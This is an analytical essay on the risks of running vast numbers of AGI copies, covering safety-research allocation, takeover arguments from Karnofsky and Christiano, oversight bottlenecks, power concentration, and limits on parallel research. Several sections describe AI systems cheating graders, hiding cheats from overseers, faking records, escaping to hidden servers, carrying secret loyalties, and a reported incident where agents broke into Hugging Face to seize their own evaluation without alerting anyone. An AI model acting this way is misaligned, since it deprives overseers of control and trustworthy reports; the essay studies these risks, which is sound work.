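If every copy does capability research, the model arrives with less than a twentieth of the safety work it would otherwise have had. Moving a fifth of the copies to safety restores the original amount and delays the model by only two weeks. But if safety work is so hard to check that each copy does only a quarter of a person's work, the company needs half its copies on safety to get the same result.

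Sixteen weeks of work by thousands of copies, as in the example, may not replace four years of work by a hundred people, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. But Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments, so half the copies might use well under half the chips.

A company could commit a fixed share of its compute to safety, but OpenAI's experience suggests that the commitment would have to be more precise than "20%". It would need to cover the compute the company has now, set the amount for each quarter, and give someone outside the product teams the power to enforce it. An agreement among rivals would be easier to keep in one way, since each would accept a similar delay and none would fall behind. The rivals would still have to agree on what counts as safety work, because training a model to follow instructions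 more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

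## The case that people would lose control of the copies

Besides sabotaging safety research, misaligned copies could try to overpower humanity. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that they could succeed if they worked together, even if none of them was more capable than a skilled person. He thinks numbers and coordination would be enough, without the superhuman inventions and schemes that writers such as Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence using to win.

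Karnofsky guesses that training an AI system built around 2036 would take 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would be over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might earn as much as a well-paid programmer or trader, and that money could be used to rent more chips, so Karnofsky thinks the number of copies could quickly reach billions.

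He asks readers to picture a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They would have no bodies here, but they could recruit human allies and operate robots remotely.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the term "human-level" is ill-specified and ignores both the breadth of human intelligence and how a system would pass from human level to superintelligence. Current models are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and 300 million copies of one model would all be poor at the same tasks. If no copy could tell when a stranger was lying to it, the copies together would be much weaker than 300 million people.

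Karnofsky also sets aside the question of why the copies would want power, and supposes that they do "for some weird reason". A complete argument needs five steps:

1. Training gives a model goals that people stand in the way of. This depends on neither number nor speed, since one slow copy could have such goals.
2. Many copies share those goals. This depends on number, and on how few different models the copies come from.
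3. People fail to notice in time. Number makes this more likely because there is more work to check, and speed because there is less time to check it.
4. The copies act together. This takes more than one copy, but it does not require them to be fast.
5. Together they overpower people and avoid being switched off. Number and speed would both help, and so would superhuman ability.

Karnofsky's essay is mainly about whether the copies could win a conflict.

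### Why training might produce a model that resists control

In the Hinton Lectures, three talks he gave in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano tried to explain where the goals would come from. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method behind modern chatbots. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, but he gave the lectures as an individual. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as people do now. In his scenario, anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

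Developers train agents by giving them tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In lectures published by 80,000 Hours, Christiano argues that this produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

Training can favour subtle cheating over honest work if the grader misses it often enough. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task scores 0.8 on average, while a cheat scores 1 if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a crude cheat nine times in ten, that cheat scores 0.1 on average, and training discourages it. If the grader catches a subtle cheat only one time in ten, that cheat scores 0.9 on average, and training favours it over honest work. For honest work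 to score higher than cheating, the grader has to catch more than a fifth of the attempts at every kind of cheat the model can find.

A model that wants high scores may go beyond cheating and resist control. People who discover a cheat may lower the score or retrain the model, so it has a reason to keep them from finding out. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports Christiano's warning that such systems would prefer people to be distracted, or to rely on tools the systems had already hacked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course, except that the agents would also see people as obstacles and aim for complete control.

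Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about the social and economic effects of AI, does not think such goals will form. In a 2023 comment on Pueyo's *OpenAI and the Biggest Threat in the History of Humanity*, he calls AI a tool that people use for their own purposes. He says a system could override its assigned goals only if someone had designed it to do so.

That would be a strong objection if developers wrote goals into a model as instructions. In practice, they choose how to score the model's behaviour, and training produces whatever behaviour scores well, so a model can learn to cheat even though nobody designed it to. Kaplan's doubts are stronger against the rest of Christiano's argument, because a model that cheats on a test may have no goal beyond the test.

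Zvi Mowshowitz finds Christiano's argument convincing, but in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* he lists several ways it could fail. A model that controlled its own score might not care about controlling anything else, or it might decide that going further was too risky. He answers that the model would still have to stop people from taking the scoring system back. To do that, it might compromise the whole company and then seize more. Mowshowitz suspects many people do not believe an incident could escalate this way, and the July incident did not go that far.

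### The same fault in every copy

If a model has the wrong goals, every copy of it starts with them. Suppose each separately trained model has a 1% chance of being misaligned. A company that somehow trained 10,000 models separately would expect about 100 to be misaligned, and the other 9,900 might notice and report them. A company that ran 10,000 copies of one model would have a 99% chance that none were misaligned and a 1% chance that all were. The expected number is 100 either way, but only the second company risks having no trustworthy copies.

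Copies share good dispositions too. If the model is honest, all its copies are, whereas a human workforce of the same size would almost certainly include some dishonest people. The owner can also test a few copies very thoroughly and apply what it learns to the rest. For ordinary problems such as careless work or petty fraud, a 1% chance that all 10,000 copies misbehave may be better than the certainty that 100 of them will. The shared risk is worse when the danger is a takeover, because 100 misaligned copies among 9,900 honest ones would have little chance of success, whereas 10,000 might succeed, and people might never get to correct the mistake.

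Testing helps only if the tests resemble the situations the copies will meet. If an unusual request triggers a fault that the testers missed, the fault will affect a few copies at a time, and people may fix it before it affects many more. But if the trigger reaches every copy on the same day, as an update to their shared software might, they could all fail at once.

Models from other companies might not have the same fault, but there may be few of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez that "the values of one to 10 minds" would direct everything, and that nobody yet knows how to choose those values. Companies also train their models in similar ways, so several models might learn to seek high scores for the same reason. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among companies would not protect people if the companies' AI systems were willing to coordinate against humans.

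### More work than people can read

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, and each produces as much text and code in a day as a person can read in an hour. If 500 reviewers each read for eight hours a day, they get through 4,000 of the 10,000 hours of reading, or 40%, and the backlog grows by 6,000 hours a day. After 30 days, the reviewers would need another 45 days to catch up, even if the copies stopped working.

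Reading 40% of the work at random would still give decent protection against a plan that left several traces. If the plan involved five separate pieces of work, the reviewers would have a 92% chance of reading at least one. With ten times as many copies, or the same copies working ten times as fast, the reviewers would read only 4% of the work, and their chance of reading at least one of the five pieces would fall to 18%. The company would need 12,500 reviewers to read everything. The reviewers would also have to recognise a piece of the plan, which would be hard if each piece looked harmless.

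Much of the output might not need a human reader, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean and automatic tests catch many errors in ordinary code. But no program can reliably tell whether a copy changed a server's settings to make the server faster or to make it easier to break into.

The volume of research is already a problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. He believes it has begun, and cites the mostly automated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture as an early example.

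Copies could do the first round of review. If they flagged the most suspicious 2% of the work in the original example, people would have 200 hours of reading a day, which 25 reviewers could manage. The company would then depend on the copies to flag the right 2%. Copies of the model that did the work might miss its mistakes or choose not to report them. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, at most six agents considered alerting a person during the Hugging Face break-in, and none did so. This is evidence against relying on copies to report one another unprompted. It is weaker evidence about copies assigned to monitor others, because the agents in the break-in were taking a test.

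The company could instead use an older, weaker model that it had more reason to trust. It could also have monitors read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Christiano thinks nobody has yet shown that either method works. He expects people to rely on AI reviewers anyway, because large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, as he told BetaKit (2026) and other outlets.

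The people who investigated the July incident had the same difficulty. According to NPR, they relied so heavily on AI systems to analyse what had happened that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, semi-jokingly called their work a "slop-vestigation".

### Less time to put mistakes right

Speed would make supervision harder even for a company with only a few copies. If a copy works 50 times as fast as a person and its supervisor goes home for 14 hours, it does 700 hours of human work before the supervisor returns, or about four months of a full-time job.

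Automatic monitors run continuously and could pause a copy within seconds of detecting something suspicious. Fast copies would still have to wait for the outside world, so speed would help them most inside computer networks, where they could look for security holes without that delay.

Christiano is also concerned about how quickly one model would replace another. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that once AI systems fully automate AI research, algorithms could improve more within six months than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind current language models.

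Suppose a company needs three months to find out how a new model might be dangerous. It has plenty of time if it builds a new model every year. But if the copies produce a better model every month, the company will have three newer models by the time it finishes, and it may have used the first model to build them.

Knowledge of what models can do already goes out of date quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) describes one of Christiano's examples, a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI systems did acceptable work on around 40% of the jobs by November 2026, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. A safety plan that relied on models being unable to do such work would have been out of date within a year.

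### Whether people could switch the copies off

A fleet needs chips and electricity, and people control both. The security entrepreneur Zack Korman made a similar objection in a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. He thinks people could "easily, trivially" defeat a country of Einsteins in a data centre. He expects smaller security failures to come before anything as bad as extinction, which would give people a chance to act. For example, if OpenAI could no longer stop its own systems, the US president could order a drone strike.

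Karnofsky accepts that the threat of a shutdown would make things harder for the copies. They would need servers that people did not know about or did not dare to attack. They might bribe, trick or threaten people into renting some, or they might stay on a company's own servers and fake the records to appear to be working normally. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave well. He compares this to civil wars, which have warning signs but can still break out quickly once the rebels see a chance of winning together.

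Running many copies on hidden servers would be difficult. By Epoch AI's figures, a thousand copies of a current model would need tens of thousands of chips, and somebody would probably notice such a large purchase. Future copies may need far fewer chips, but for now the easiest place to hide many copies would be the data centre where their owner already runs them.

Christiano's scenario also begins inside a company. The AI systems take control of it, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, gaining power at each stage. He expects them to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and the design of new weapons. He told his audience that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster.

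By that stage, switching the systems off would require many people to agree. Shapira points out that nobody holds a single off button for all the AI companies. Each company or country would be giving up systems that its rivals might keep using. According to BetaKit, Christiano thinks the systems could also disrupt attempts to coordinate. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, says in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer* that a working off switch would need a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model could not crack, disable, or delete when copying itself.

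Korman's objection is strongest while the copies are still in a few buildings and their owner can do without them. It weakens as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on them, because a shutdown would then do a lot of damage and people would hesitate to order one on ambiguous evidence.

Karnofsky says that running only a few copies would not remove the danger. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of a world with plenty of chips as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In such a world, a single escaped copy could earn money, rent servers and start more copies.

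### How likely Christiano thinks a takeover is

Christiano told his Toronto audience that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he does not expect them to go as fast as possible. These odds are his own judgement, and he said he has no model that produces them and no similar past events to compare with.

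His near-term risk estimates have changed quickly. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. By mid-November he thought the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Between the two estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He had also seen evidence from Anthropic and METR that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over the previous six to twelve months.

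That evidence bears more on how soon very capable systems might arrive than on whether they would try to take over. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, expects AI to make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction in the near term. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Both views are about extinction, so they are not directly comparable with Christiano's, which is about a takeover that people might survive.

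Fairly small disagreements about each step can lead to very different odds. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a 33% chance of takeover, while 50% for each step gives 3%. To reach Christiano's even odds, each step would need a probability of about 87%. But takeover could also happen in other ways, such as through a single superintelligence that needs no help from other copies, and anyone who thinks those are likely should give a higher overall probability.

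## The case that whoever owns the copies would gain too much power

Even if developers solved alignment completely, so that every copy did exactly what its owner wanted, people might still have good reason to fear the owner.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a thought experiment from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which a "country of geniuses" with perhaps 50 million inhabitants appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Amodei asks, among other things, what would happen if a dictator or a rogue company had built and controlled it. Such an owner might be able to dominate the world. The question also applies to Amodei's own firm, which is one of the companies trying to build such a country.

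Daniel Kokotajlo said in a television interview in September 2026 that "whoever controls this army of superintelligences would be able to control the country," according to *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026). He thinks that even if a company kept control of its systems, a tiny group would have more power than any such group has ever had.

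In another interview, reported in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, Kokotajlo also says that three heads of leading AI companies, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, each worry that a rival who reached AGI first could become a dictator. That fear gives each of them a motive to keep racing. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects that Amodei treats the race as beyond anyone's control, when leaders like him are choosing to take part.

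### How a short lead could widen

Suppose two developers do research at the same pace, but one is six months ahead. The leader's copies become good enough to take over its research, which then goes ten times faster. The rival continues at the old pace for another six months, until its own copies can take over its research. The table shows each developer's progress in months of work at the old pace, starting from where the rival was when the leader sped up.

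| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 36 | 3 | 33 |
| 6 | 66 | 6 | 60 |
| 12 | 126 | 66 | 60 |

By the time the rival speeds up, the leader has made as much progress as would have taken five years at the old pace. The rival is still only six months behind on the calendar, since it will reach the leader's current position in another six months, but those six months now contain ten times as much progress. ChatGPT did not exist five years before the end of 2026, and a company with today's models would have little trouble outcompeting one with only the models of that time.

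On these numbers, the leader could gain at most five years, because the example assumes that the full speed-up arrives at once and that the rival gets no help. If the leader's speed-up rose steadily from one to ten times over the six months, the leader would make two years and nine months of progress. A rival whose slightly weaker copies already made its research three times faster would reach the leader's starting point in two months, and the leader would have made 20 months of progress by then. Whether research would go ten times faster is disputed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance of a runaway speed-up from better software alone within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

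The leader could also lose its lead quickly if someone stole its weights and research secrets. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that companies should pause work on algorithms until they can protect both. He warns that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. Theft would close the gap between the leader and the thief, but everyone else would still be as far behind as before.

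The example assumes that the speed-up stays at ten. If progress kept accelerating, the gap would keep growing too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a toy model of two economies that follow the same growth curve and differ only in that one started earlier, by a fixed time c. Under ordinary exponential growth, the later economy's size at time t is e^t and the leader's is e^(t+c), so the leader is always e^c times as large. If growth itself speeds up, so that size is e^(t²), the ratio grows over time. With c equal to 1, the leader is e^(2t+1) times as large, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

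A real leader would probably not rely on the curve alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse list ways, most of them legal, to turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. The leader could buy up rare minerals and good sites for power stations before others saw their value, file huge numbers of patents, build solar farms on the high seas where the law is unclear, or lobby for regulations that suited it.

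However, a company five years ahead in research would still have to build what it designed, such as much better robots, and its government and rivals would be watching while it did. The lead is most dangerous where software alone is enough to exploit it, as in hacking, persuasion, finance and military planning.

### Fewer people who could refuse

Every dictator has needed soldiers, police, clerks and tax collectors, and any of them may refuse to obey. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

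MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this protection would disappear if AI systems did the work of the state. An automated police force or army would obey any order from its commander, including one to put down a peaceful protest. UIC Law Library highlights a similar fear in Amodei's essay, that of "a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones". MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit into a single large aircraft hangar, so a frontier AI company might build such a force in secret.

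Nobody has built those drones, and armies still consist mainly of people. For now, a company that used its copies against a government would have to rely on hacking and money, or on human allies who could change their minds. The argument already applies much more strongly inside the AI companies, because research and coding are the first jobs they are automating.

Their staff have sometimes restrained them. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company, which put about $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after a public outcry and protests from its employees, Sözcü reports. A company whose researchers were all copies would have far fewer employees to protest, and perhaps nobody to resign.

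Kokotajlo (2026) told senators in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that people at AI companies are now like managers with AI employees. If the companies automate AI research, he expects swarms hundreds of times larger than the thousand or so agents that attacked Hugging Face. People would then be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AI systems, and they would depend on those systems to explain what was going on. A board can still give orders, but one determined person can win over or mislead a dozen directors much more easily than a thousand engineers who work on the code every day.

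Workers elsewhere would lose influence more slowly. Today, a government that mistreats its people risks strikes and a fall in tax revenue. If copies and robots did most of the work, employers who no longer needed workers would have no reason to fear strikes. Most income would go to the owners of capital and land, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would become increasingly hard for anyone else to regain influence by working hard. Amodei raises this danger separately from a deliberate seizure of power. He writes that the country of geniuses might still concentrate wealth radically even if it just traded peacefully with everyone.

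### Copies loyal to one person

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined how a small group might use AI to take over a state. They worry particularly about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

A head of government could replace officials with copies that are openly loyal only to him, and present this as an efficiency measure. Every step might be lawful, but if he later ignored a court ruling or an election result, no official would be left to object.

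Giving a model a secret loyalty would take more skill. A chief executive, a few engineers or a foreign spy could train it to behave normally until a particular person asked for help. The company might then sell copies to ministries, banks and the army. Because all the copies would have the same weights, one act of tampering would affect all these institutions at once. The copies might also build the same loyalty into the models they helped design.

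Copies would also make a plot easier to hide. If a plan needs 20 people, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them will is 64%. If copies replace 18 of those people, the chance drops to about 10%.

Someone trying to seize power with copies of an AGI would face the same alignment problem as honest developers. A model that cheats on its tests may cheat that person too, which makes it harder today to build copies that reliably follow their orders. But progress in alignment would remove this obstacle for everyone, including people with bad intentions, so who controls the copies matters more as alignment improves.

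Developers could train the copies to refuse to help anyone, including the head of the company, take power unlawfully. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules of this kind, along with audits for hidden loyalties. A copy trained this way might be harder to bribe or frighten than a soldier. But if the chief executive can order the copies retrained, he can remove the refusal. The rule therefore protects people only if changing the weights requires the consent of several people who do not depend on him.

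Past dictatorships were also vulnerable because supporters drift away and rulers die. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy their texts without changing them. An owner could copy loyal AI systems in the same way, preserving both the regime's staff and its values. This is speculative, but it is a reason to take even a small chance of such a regime seriously, because people might not get a second chance to remove it.

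### Access follows compute

Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that for a while, anyone could use the best AI system in the world for $20 a month. He thinks that era is over. Companies increasingly get better answers by having a model think for longer, and they have to pay for the extra inference every time someone uses the model. OpenAI had introduced a subscription that cost ten times as much, and Ord expected the price of the best results to keep rising.

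The gap between rich and poor users can be thought of as a delay. If the best copies cost $10,000 an hour when they first appeared and the cost fell tenfold each year, they would cost $10 an hour after three years. If the cost fell fourfold each year, a rate that Genewein and colleagues treat as conservative, it would take five years. During that time, anyone who could afford the original price would have the copies' advice, while others would have to use something worse. Ord adds that costs will eventually stop falling, and nobody knows whether ordinary people will be able to afford the final price.

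Ord is less worried about rich customers than about the AI companies themselves. A company could use a million times the normal amount of inference on a project, either for itself or at its government's request. The project would take only as much compute as a million ordinary users, so a company with hundreds of millions of users could run it without any obvious sign from outside. Many rules apply only to models that companies release, so outsiders might not learn what an internal model could do. He wants governments to require companies to disclose the capabilities of their best internal models.

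Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their compute on AI research and development. He suggested cutting that to, for example, 10% and using the rest to serve customers, do safety research and lower prices. The cut would slow the race to automate research and give outsiders a larger share of the copies.

### Whether the power would spread instead

Knowledge of how to build AI systems has spread quickly so far. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. At that pace, a company may have a new capability to itself for only a few months.

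According to Genewein and colleagues, the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance has also fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023, depending on the study. They expect that at least the work today's models can do will become a commodity, sold by interchangeable suppliers. Almost anyone could then pay a few dollars for the kind of run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in 2026.

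More expensive inference might help spread power among companies, even as it divides their customers. When training accounts for nearly all the cost, the company with the best model can serve each extra customer for almost nothing and take most of the market, as happens with software. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if most of the cost comes from running the model, the industry will look more like hammer-making, where each hammer costs something to produce and many firms can survive. Stolen weights would also be worth less to a thief without the chips to run them. But the profits might go to chipmakers, and one company dominates that market.

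RAND, an American research organisation, published a more radical version of the argument in 2026. Its author holds that a collective superintelligence already exists, spread across millions of models, agents and applications, and that regulating a handful of leading companies cannot control it. This stretches the word "superintelligence" a long way. Millions of separate applications that nobody directs cannot match many copies of an AGI working on one owner's plan. But the author is right that a great deal of capability is already beyond any single company's control.

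This is fairly reassuring about prices and competition, but much less so about a seizure of power. Cheap copies of last year's model are enough for most office work, while a struggle for power depends on who has the better model and runs more copies of it. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for adversarial situations such as cyber-defence, where the best models may be needed and both sides would have a reason to spend far more on them. If research ran ten times faster, a four-month lag would also amount to more than three years of progress at the old pace.

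Even if everyone had the same model, owners with more compute could do more research. If a company could run a million copies and a university 10,000, the company would have a hundred times the research labour. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of how much effort researchers duplicate, its research would be about thirty times faster than the university's. Publishing the weights would not close this gap, because the university would still need more chips.

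Several large fleets under separate control would protect people. If five companies had equal fleets and one of them tried to seize power, the other four together would have four times its copies. This protection could fail if one company pulled ahead or if several joined forces. Merging the fleets under the state would not help either. In an interview described by Burg and Jekielek, Kokotajlo said that nationalising the industry would shift the power to the president, "and then you have to worry about that too". A legislature and courts with their own strong AI systems would be better placed to check a president who had such systems, but they would need enough compute to keep up.

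### The dangers of giving everyone a fleet

Some technologies are dangerous in anyone's hands, and the chance that somebody will use them grows as more people have them. If 100 million people could get a copy to help them make a deadly virus, and one in a million wanted to, 100 people would have to be stopped. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a burst of technological progress would lower the skill and money needed to engineer a pathogen. They think a single release could kill most people on Earth unless there were large preparations, such as stockpiles of protective suits. They note that a swarm of drones currently costs much less to build than to defend against.

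Computer security is a more mixed case, because software can be repaired faster than medicine can treat people. An OpenAI project found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that most servers run on, and Genewein and colleagues expect such feats to become cheap. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine take it over. The same system also drafted the repairs, so wide access would help defenders as well as attackers, provided the defenders installed the repairs in time.

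Open weights make these dangers harder to control, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. A company that keeps its weights can at least refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who make them, but people who fear the company worry about that same power over customers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose keeping access to the best systems open to many parties, and spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. Broad access would not require publishing the weights of every model, because a hospital, a newspaper or an opposition party could rent powerful copies that refuse to design viruses. Somebody would still have to decide which requests the copies refuse, and a government with that power could easily block requests that were merely inconvenient to it.

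In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a sequel to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's team proposes slowing AI development so that the power it brings can be shared. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment and on sharing the technology's power. The two governments would have to make the deal while neither was sure of winning, because a government that expected to gain a five-year lead within months would have much less reason to sign.

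## The case that extra copies soon add little

Sceptics accept that a company could one day run a million copies of an AGI, but they doubt that the last 900,000 would make much difference. If they are right, running many copies will not do a century of research in a decade, and the company with the most copies will have less of an advantage than its rivals fear.

The futurist Ramez Naam made this case in October 2026, after comparing the performance of AI agent teams of different sizes. He concluded that adding agents speeds up work but helps much less with solving harder problems. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become far better at dividing problems among themselves.

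### A formula for the pace of research

Economists often describe technological progress with a short formula:

growth in technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology, so growth is the percentage by which A rises each year. The constant α sets the scale. The exponent λ, or parallelisability, determines how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

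Economists use a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ, to describe how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually below 1, because researchers often repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. With a large number of AGI copies, small differences in λ greatly change the speed of research.

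| Increase in researchers | Pace at λ = 0.5 | Pace at λ = 0.7 | Pace at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 126 times | 1,000 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 16,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that a hundred times the effort makes research about thirty times faster, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74.

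Even the column for 0.5 contains large speed-ups, so a λ below 1 does not prove the sceptics right, but it does mean that finishing sooner takes more computing in total. Suppose a project would take one copy 1,000 days. At λ = 0.5, a thousand copies would finish it in 32 days but use about 32,000 copy-days. Each further halving of the time doubles the total copy-days. The thousandth copy adds less than 2% of the speed that the first one did.

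The table also holds A fixed, but research gets harder as A rises. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, a thousand times as many researchers start at 32 times the old pace. They slow to 16 times the old pace once technology is twice as good, and return to the old pace once it is 32 times as good. To keep up the initial pace, the owner would have to quadruple the number of copies each time A doubled.

Better technology might supply those copies by making each one cheaper to run, and the added copies could then improve the technology further. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Toby Ord also said that self-improving AI probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion.

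### Why the formula may fail for very large fleets

If λ is above zero, the formula allows research to go arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. He imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers joined the project, they could not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Yet at λ = 0.5, the formula implies that 2.8 billion times as many engineers would make a year's improvements in that time.

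Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues that a second robot factory doubles output, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's blueprint. More researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

Many experiments have steps that must wait for earlier steps, so extra copies cannot shorten them. More chips would let the copies run more experiments side by side, but each would take just as long until somebody built faster chips or found a quicker way to test a design.

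The copies also could not avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once. If a model had 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross the structure that stored them all. Researchers have to choose a few to try, and they choose better after seeing some results.

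A million copies would also have to coordinate their work by making plans that do not overlap, learning from one another's results, spreading out over the promising directions and fitting their findings together. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelization technology". He argues that those available at any given time let a project make good use of only so many researchers, and that any more are wasted.

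Suppose a project's tools can handle exactly as many copies as it runs today. If the number of copies grows tenfold each year and the number the tools can handle grows threefold, then after three years the project will have 1,000 times as many copies but will be able to use only 27 times as many. More than 97% of the copies will add nothing.

What happens after AI systems take over AI research depends on how quickly those tools improve. Trammell considers three cases, in all of which the feedback from better AI would be strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion if research could be divided without limit:

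1. The tools improve at least as quickly as the supply of research effort grows. The limit never matters, and progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
2. The tools improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of research effort. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
3. The tools improve only quickly enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

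Past growth is a poor guide to which case would hold. Trammell thinks research was usually limited by the number of researchers, and much less often by ways to organise them. Historical estimates of λ therefore come from a time when the second limit hardly mattered, and the century-in-a-decade forecast extends such an estimate to a ten-million-fold increase in effort.

Trammell's position is milder than Naam's. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he accepts that the limit might not even delay it. He thinks switching from people to copies could cause a large one-time increase in the limit, because copies may be much easier to coordinate. But he thinks hardly anyone has studied how high the new limit would be.

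He suggests finding out by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The period has to be fixed because a group that works for months also slows down as it uses up the easy ideas, and the test has to separate that effect from the inefficiency of working in parallel. Researchers could also examine past improvements to see which ones depended on earlier discoveries. A large enough group could have found the others all at once.

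### What teams of agents have gained so far

Nobody has published a test like Trammell's with thousands of agents, but measurements exist for smaller groups. Understanding AI reports that Ord put λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Ord noted that this is very close to economists' estimates for teams of people. By his estimate, sixteen copies would finish a job four to seven times as fast as one.

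OpenAI sells access to teams of agents that work in parallel. The "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 runs four agents by default, and OpenAI also tried 16 on two tests, one of finding information on the web and one of software security. On both, the larger teams reached better scores in less time but used more compute.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, includes results for larger teams of agents. According to Understanding AI, the biggest improvement came from increasing the team from one agent to ten. When every team had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. On that task, the extra agents produced the same result sooner.

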